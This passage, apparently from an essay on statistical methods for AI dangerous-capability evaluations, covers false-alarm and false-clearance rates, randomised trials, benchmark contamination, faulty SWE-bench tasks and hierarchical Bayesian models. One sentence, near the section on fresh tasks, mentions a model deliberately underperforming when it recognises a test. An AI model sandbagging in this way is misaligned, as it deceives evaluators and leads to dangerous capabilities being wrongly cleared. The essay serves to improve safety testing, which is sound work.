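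2. Average them within each domain and over the whole battery.
3. Report the whole battery when its average reaches 20, a domain when its average reaches 60 and a capability when its own e-process reaches 180. Report each node only after every node above it.
4. Stop collecting attempts on a capability once it is reported or its tasks run out.

Each threshold is 1 divided by the corresponding level in Meinshausen's rule. His proof still applies, because each boundary null reaches its threshold with probability at most its level, however often the developer checks the results. The FWER therefore stays at or below 5% at any stopping time.

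With averages, the tree never blocks an alarm for a single capability. If the exploit development e-process reaches 180, the cyber average is at least 60 and the battery average at least 20, even if the other eight e-processes are near zero. For the model that solves 60% of exploit tasks and 2% of everything else, which the pooled count nearly always misses, the exploit e-process reaches 180 after about 15 attempts on average. Weaker capabilities are harder to detect than with Meinshausen's fixed-size test, because an alarm after all 100 tasks requires 21 successes instead of 19.

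For nine capabilities, the developer could also run the full closed test on the same averages. The full test reports everything the tree reports, and sometimes more, so the tree's main advantage is its simplicity in batteries with hundreds of capabilities.

### Moving attempts between capabilities

Once some capabilities have clear results, a developer will want to use the remaining attempts on those whose results are still unclear. Whether this still controls false positives depends on the test.

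A fixed-size test produces more false alarms if the developer adds tasks whenever the count falls just short of the cut-off. Suppose the developer raises an alarm for exploit development at 16 or more successes in 100 tasks, but runs another 100 if the count is between 13 and 15 and then raises an alarm at 28 or more in 200. Each cut-off is valid on its own, but a model with a true success rate of exactly 10% triggers a false alarm 5.8% of the time, up from 4.0% with the first test alone.

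If the developer instead extends the exploit test because of the vulnerability-discovery results, the error rate depends on how the two tests' results are related. When they are independent, the decision to extend does not depend on luck on the exploit tasks, and the false-alarm rate stays below 5%. When they rise and fall together, perhaps because both task sets use the same software, a promising vulnerability-discovery count makes a lucky exploit count more likely. If the two counts always match, the rate is 5.8% again. The pooled root test is less sensitive to how the developer divides attempts among task sets. If every true rate is at most 10% and the total stays at 900 attempts, each attempt has at most a 10% chance of success whichever task set it comes from.

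Reallocating attempts also invalidates the lower thresholds that Dubey and Huo calculated for a known maximum. Those thresholds assume a particular schedule, such as one attempt per capability in every round. If the developer stops testing one capability while its evidence is high, that evidence stays in the joint e-processes and can no longer fall, so a false rejection may become more likely. The original threshold of 1/α remains valid because skipping a round leaves the gambler's money unchanged. A developer who may want to move attempts should therefore use 1/α from the start, rather than switch to it after seeing results.

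Even the 1/α threshold is valid only if the next attempt still satisfies the null, given everything seen so far. If the developer ran the hardest exploit tasks first, a model could fail 36 in a row and be cleared despite solving well over 10% of the full set. Under this condition, the developer can safely choose which capability to test next, but must choose the next task within that capability at random.

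## When guarantees fail for a fixed benchmark suite

All the tests so far treat a model's results as random draws. In a randomised experiment, the experimenter creates that randomness, for instance by assigning treatments at random. A fixed suite is a benchmark with tasks chosen by its makers and given unchanged to every model, and it may contain no deliberate randomness. A developer can still apply the same formulas to the scores, but the p-values then depend on assumptions about the tasks and the answers, and those assumptions are false for some well-known benchmarks.

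### Why random assignment gives exact p-values

Ronald Fisher described the classic example in 1935. A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, serves them in random order and asks her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so if she cannot taste the difference, she will pick the right four with probability 1/70, or 1.4%. The calculation needs no other assumption about the woman or the tea, because the experimenter makes every order equally likely. It holds even if she favours certain patterns, as Hemerik and Goeman (2019) point out in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*.

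Randomised trials work the same way. If a treatment makes no difference to anyone, each participant would have had the same result in either group. The analyst can therefore reassign the group labels on paper in every way the randomisation could have, and recalculate the difference between the groups each time. The p-value is the share of reassignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

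In *What is a randomization test?*, Zhang and Zhao (2022) reserve the term "randomisation test" for tests that use only randomness the researchers introduced. They call the same calculation on other data a quasi-randomisation test. Suppose one researcher pairs similar patients and decides by lot which of each pair gets a drug. Another finds patients who already took the drug and matches each with a similar patient who did not. Both can calculate a p-value by swapping the labels within pairs, and they can get the same result. But the second researcher has to assume that the patients in each pair were interchangeable apart from the drug, and an unnoticed difference could make that false.

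Zhang and Zhao's main example is an Australian trial in which six hospital wards lost their weekend allied health services one after another, in random order. They tested whether patients then stayed longer. The wards could have lost the service in 720 different orders, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.0014. Reshuffling this order gave a p-value of 0.083 in the simplest comparison. When they instead reshuffled patients' wards or months of admission, as if those had also been randomized, the p-value fell below 0.0001. The effect may well be real, since the valid test gave 0.004 after they adjusted for differences between wards, but the tests without a basis in the design greatly overstated the certainty that six wards could provide.

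### A randomised trial of novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study of dangerous capabilities, does have this basis. It tested whether language models (LLMs) help people with little laboratory experience carry out steps similar to those for making a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked for eight weeks on five harmless stand-in tasks: pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a non-pathogenic virus and RNA measurement. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

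The primary endpoint, which the researchers chose in advance as the main test, was success in all three of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people in the LLM group achieved it (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). If LLM access made no difference, the same nine people would have succeeded in either group, and random assignment would have put at least four of them in the LLM group with probability 0.759, which is the p-value of Fisher's exact test.

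Hong and colleagues originally planned a test based on a normal approximation, but replaced it because so few people succeeded. They also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success. They made both changes before they knew who was in which group, so neither change could favour one group and the false-positive rate stayed at its nominal level.

How they handled multiple tests is more debatable. Success on each of the last four tasks was a secondary endpoint, and they tested each at 0.05 without a correction. They argue that a correction would be overly conservative because each task reflects a distinct skill. That is reasonable for a reader who cares about only one skill. But a reader who would take success on any of the four as evidence that LLMs help novices faces up to an 18.5% chance of a false positive if the tests are independent. The fixed chains of tests common in drug trials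 would have stopped at the primary endpoint and allowed no secondary claims.

The choice matters only for cell culture, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). But Holm's procedure for four tests requires the smallest P value to be at most 0.0125, so this result would not be significant after correction. This comparison is also weaker than the full one, because attendance came after randomization and may have depended on the assigned group. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), but this was one of five comparisons of time to success. The paper's discussion states that LLM access improved cell culture performance, which is a stronger claim than these results justify.

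The main result does not clear the models either, because its null hypothesis was that LLMs do not help, and failing to reject that hypothesis does not show it is true. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

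Random assignment also does not rule out every other explanation for a difference between the groups. The two groups worked in separate rooms, so the room could have contributed to any difference. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so a difference in virus production could come entirely from a difference in cell culture. The p-value concerns the effect that models available in summer 2025 had on these participants, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

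### What is random in a benchmark score

A benchmark run can contain three kinds of randomness, each supporting a different claim:

| What is random | What a repetition would change | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | The answers to the same tasks | The model's average success rate on this suite, with these settings |
| The choice of tasks | The tasks | Its success rate on the larger pool from which someone drew the tasks |
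| Assignment to conditions | Which participants or tasks get which condition | The effect of the condition on those participants or tasks |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation between reruns of the same tasks prediction noise and variation from the choice of tasks data noise. The variance of a single result is the sum of their variances. Suppose one model solves each of 100 exploit tasks 10% of the time, and another always solves the same ten and fails the rest. If both rerun the same tasks, the first model's score will have a standard deviation of 3, while the second will score ten every time. On new random samples of 100 tasks from the same large pool, both scores would have a standard deviation of 3. The spread between reruns therefore cannot be used to judge how well a score would carry over to other tasks, but Wang notes that some evaluations report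 only this spread.

Repeated attempts can make this mistake look like strong evidence. Suppose a model always solves the same six of 100 tasks. The clearance p-value is 0.12, too high to clear the model. If the developer runs every task 20 times and counts 120 successes in 2,000 attempts, the same formula gives a p-value below one in a billion, although the extra runs provide no information about tasks outside the suite.

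Reruns are the right evidence for a claim about the suite alone. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where the goal is to know those particular answers. If the model's outputs vary independently, the battery's cut-offs of four and 16 solved tasks are also valid for the average success rate on a fixed set of 100. They are slightly cautious, because a score varies less when tasks differ in difficulty than when all are equally hard. However, few safety decisions depend on the suite alone, because a developer wants to know about exploits in general rather than 100 particular ones.

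NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The trade publication ExecutiveGov describes the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as an estimate of performance across a broader population of similar questions.

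When a developer compares two models on the same tasks, much of the data noise cancels, because similar models tend to do badly on the same tasks. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different if their scores are treated as unrelated. Comparing them task by task and averaging many answers lowers this to between two and four points. A test against a fixed 10% threshold has no second model to compare with, so the data noise does not cancel.

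### Swapping labels between two models

Consider a relative assessment of a new model against an older one, with this invented result for ten tasks and one attempt per model on each:

| Both solve | Both fail | Only the new model solves | Only the old model solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

To test the difference, the developer can swap the two models' labels on any of the tasks. Swaps change the outcome only on the six tasks where the results differ, which gives 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. Only the observed arrangement favours the new model this strongly, so the one-sided p-value is 1/64, or 0.016.

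This calculation is exact if the models' outputs are random, the runs are independent and the null hypothesis is that both models draw their answers to each task from the same distribution. If both solve a particular task with probability *p*, the chance that only the new model solves it is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that only the old one does is the same. Each disagreement is therefore equally likely to favor either model, however hard the task is, and the chance that six disagreements all favor the new model is 1 in 64.

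Now suppose each model always gives the same answer to the same task, so every rerun would give the same table. Two models with the same output distributions would then agree on every task, so a single disagreement disproves the null without a p-value. Counting also shows which model solves more of these ten tasks, by seven to one. The 1/64 is calculated from swapped results that neither model could produce.

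Choosing tasks at random can make the test valid again. If the developer drew the ten tasks at random from a large pool, and the two models would solve equally many tasks in that pool, then tasks that only the new model can solve are as common there as tasks that only the old one can solve. Each disagreement in the sample is therefore a fair coin toss. For tasks with partial credit, equal averages are not enough. Hemerik and Goeman explain that the corresponding test for scores, which flips the sign of each difference, requires the differences to be independent and symmetric around zero. A model that usually scores slightly lower but occasionally much higher would break the symmetry.

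A claim about a model's capability needs statistics even when the model's output is deterministic. A flowchart in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, leads from deterministic output to "no need for statistics", which is right only for claims about the suite itself. Wang gives a counterexample with two deterministic models, one that answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and one that answers 52. If the questions are a random sample, scores like these have a standard deviation of about five, so the difference is weak evidence of which model would do better on other questions.

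### Tasks chosen for convenience and tasks that resemble each other

Benchmark makers rarely draw tasks at random from a defined pool. They use tasks they can find, write or grade automatically. The resulting suite can cause false alarms if it is easier than the real capability, or false clearances if it leaves out what the model does well.

In a hypothetical example of the second, half of all exploit tasks concern web applications, where the model succeeds 30% of the time, and half concern memory errors, where it succeeds 2% of the time. Its overall rate is 16%, well above the threshold. If the suite's makers wrote 90 memory-error tasks and only ten web tasks because memory errors were easier to collect, the model would solve about five tasks on average, and the developer would have a 46% chance of clearing it. A larger suite with the same mix would not help, but with 100 tasks drawn at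 random from all exploit tasks, the chance would be below 0.1%.

Tasks that resemble each other cause a different problem. They leave the average score unchanged but make it vary more than the formulas assume. The table returns to the example of 100 tasks from ten templates, for a model with a true rate of exactly 10% and the ordinary cut-offs. The middle row uses a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from template to template:

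| Relation between tasks from the same template | False clearance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| The model solves all ten or none | 35% | 26% |

Both errors rise, so this fault favours whichever claim the developer is testing for.

Clustered standard errors are the usual correction, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* proposed them for language models. The analyst measures how much results vary between templates rather than between individual tasks. The method estimates that variation from the data and relies on a normal approximation, so it needs a reasonably large number of templates and may be unreliable with ten. In the worst case, where tasks from one template always succeed or fail together, each template counts as a single attempt. The developer would then need 29 templates without a success to clear the capability,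 however many tasks each contains. The analyst must also know which tasks belong together, which is hard to tell when two tasks share an obscure trick, though easy if the makers record their templates.

### Using the same tasks twice

In the tree of hypotheses, each exploit task counts towards the whole battery, the cyber domain and exploit development. In their policy trials, Bowers and colleagues get a valid test at every node because officials randomly assigned people within each block. They contrast this with tree testing in genomics, where analysts use the same data at every node and must assume that the conditions for valid tests hold. A capability battery is closer to the genomics case because it has no random assignment.

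Sharing tasks across levels adds false alarms in an alarm tree and false clearances in a clearance tree. Meinshausen's rule accounts for this only if each test is valid by itself. Rerunning the same tasks for each level would help only with the randomness in the outputs, because a model that always gives the same answers would get the same lucky or unlucky results each time.

Developers also reuse tasks when they choose a prompt or a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. Suppose a developer tries five scaffolds on the same 100 exploit tasks and reports the best score. If the model's true rate is exactly 10% with each scaffold and the five scores are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 18% instead of 4%. These false alarms make release decisions more cautious. The developer should still search for the best scaffold and accept some extra alarms,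 because an attacker would search for it too.

Reporting the lowest of the five scores would raise the chance of a false clearance from 2.4% to 11%. A developer who checks the software for faults only when a score is surprisingly high is partly selecting for low scores, even if unintentionally.

The developer can avoid both distortions by choosing the scaffold on a random half of the tasks and testing on the other half, but this reduces power considerably. With 50 test tasks, clearing a capability requires at most one success, and the chance of clearing one with a true rate of 2% drops from 95% to 74%. Raising an alarm requires at least ten successes, and the chance of detecting a true rate of 20% drops from 87% to 56%.

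### Contaminated and faulty tasks

Two audits of programming benchmarks found serious problems in suites that many developers relied on. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public software projects. The model must fix a fault in each, and hidden tests check the fix. Expert engineers screened the problems in 2024, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious defects in many of them and signs that models had seen some of the answers.

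Contamination means that benchmark tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. OpenAI first suspected it when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

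Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, so contamination mostly causes false alarms. If a model with a true rate of 10% has memorised eight of the 100 exploit tasks, it will trigger an alarm about 71% of the time. A model that has memorised the same eight but can solve no others will still score eight, and the developer cannot clear it. But contamination can hide a danger in a relative assessment. If the older model had memorised many answers and the new one has not, a real improvement may leave the score unchanged.

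Faulty tasks can also raise or lower the score. OpenAI's auditors examined 138 problems, 27.6% of the suite, that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material defects in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required solution details that the problem description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. Both faults cause correct solutions to fail and make the model look less capable, which makes false clearance more likely.

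This one-sidedness comes partly from the audit's design. OpenAI looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but would mostly miss tests that were too lenient, since models tend to pass those. The 59.4% also does not apply to the 362 problems the audit left out.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew that advice within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. The review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the review by engineers found 249 (34.1%).

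This second audit did find lenient tests, which accept incomplete solutions and so make false alarms more likely. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for only 4.1%. The other faults were mainly overly strict tests and descriptions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, all of which tend to lower scores.

Neither benchmark directly tests a dangerous capability, but OpenAI says results like these inform its deployment and safety decisions. If 20 exploit tasks in the invented battery rejected every correct solution, the false-clearance rate for a model that solves 10% of sound tasks would rise from 2.4% to 8.8%. Five tasks that accept any answer would be enough to keep a model that can't solve any sound task from being cleared.

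If the developer finds the 20 impossible tasks in time, it can drop them and allow three successes in the remaining 80, which brings the false-clearance rate back to 3.5%. It needs to choose which tasks to drop without knowing how the model did on them, or at least examine successes as closely as failures. Otherwise it could bias the model's success rate, because dropping faulty tasks only where the model failed raises the rate, and dropping them only where it succeeded lowers it.

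A model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test is also more likely to be wrongly cleared, and no correction for multiple testing can fix this.

### Fresh tasks and random designs

Testing on tasks that a model's developer has never seen is the most direct way to prevent contamination, and it also prevents anyone from tuning a scaffold on the test. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experts write privately. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme to test models on datasets their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

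Keeping tasks secret does not make them representative, because experts who write 100 private exploit tasks still choose which exploits to include. The developer or an outside evaluator can get a valid guarantee by building a larger pool, say 1,000 tasks, and drawing 100 at random for each model. The false-clearance rate for the pool is then at most 2.4% at the battery's ordinary cut-off, even if the model always gives the same answers. This guarantee covers only the pool, which may not represent the real capability. Writing 1,000 expert-level tasks is also expensive, and tasks may leak once evaluators start using them.

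Random assignment tests whether a condition makes a difference, not whether a success rate exceeds 10%. It is most useful when a first attempt affects the next, as it does with people, who learn from it. To find out whether a new tool helps a deterministic model, the developer can run every task with and without it. For novices in a laboratory, however, randomisation is the only convincing way to separate the model's help from the participants' own ability. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows that such a trial can take a lot of resources even when its result is inconclusive.

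### Modelling the structure instead

Hierarchical Bayesian models can be used to analyse benchmarks that lack random sampling. Luettgau and colleagues group attempts by task, tasks by subdomain and subdomains by domain. The analyst assumes a probability distribution for how success rates vary at each level, sets a prior distribution for what is plausible before testing, and estimates everything together. The estimate for one capability therefore also draws on data from related ones, which statisticians call partial pooling. Luettgau and colleagues present this as a way to get stable estimates from fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The method also handles clustered tasks directly and can give the probability that the tested AI model exceeds a threshold. They consider this more useful than treating scores of 24.9% and 25.1% as different when the threshold is 25%.

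They also state that the estimates need no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single model produces all of them. This holds in a limited sense, since partial pooling draws extreme results towards their group's average, so fewer capabilities stand out by chance. But unlike Holm's procedure, it does not strongly control the FWER. The developer's false alarm rate depends on the prior, the assumed distributions and the cut-off for action.

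Partial pooling can also hide an isolated danger. Suppose the prior for a cyber capability is a beta distribution centred on 3%, with as much weight as 100 tasks, and the model solves 16 of the 100 exploit tasks. The estimate is then (3 + 16)/200, or 9.5%, just below the threshold, although the ordinary test would raise an alarm. If the model had solved 60, the estimate would be 31.5%, well above the threshold. A full hierarchical model would estimate from the data how strongly to pool, but with only three capabilities per domain, that estimate would depend heavily on the analyst's prior.

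Hong and colleagues used both approaches on the same trial. Because so few participants completed the main sequence, they also fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that LLM access makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The model uses more of the information in the data than the exact test, and several alternative models gave broadly similar overall estimates. But the researchers chose the five tasks themselves, so the estimate for a typical task assumes that unseen tasks resemble those five. The trial's p-value of 0.759 is based on random assignment and does not require that assumption.
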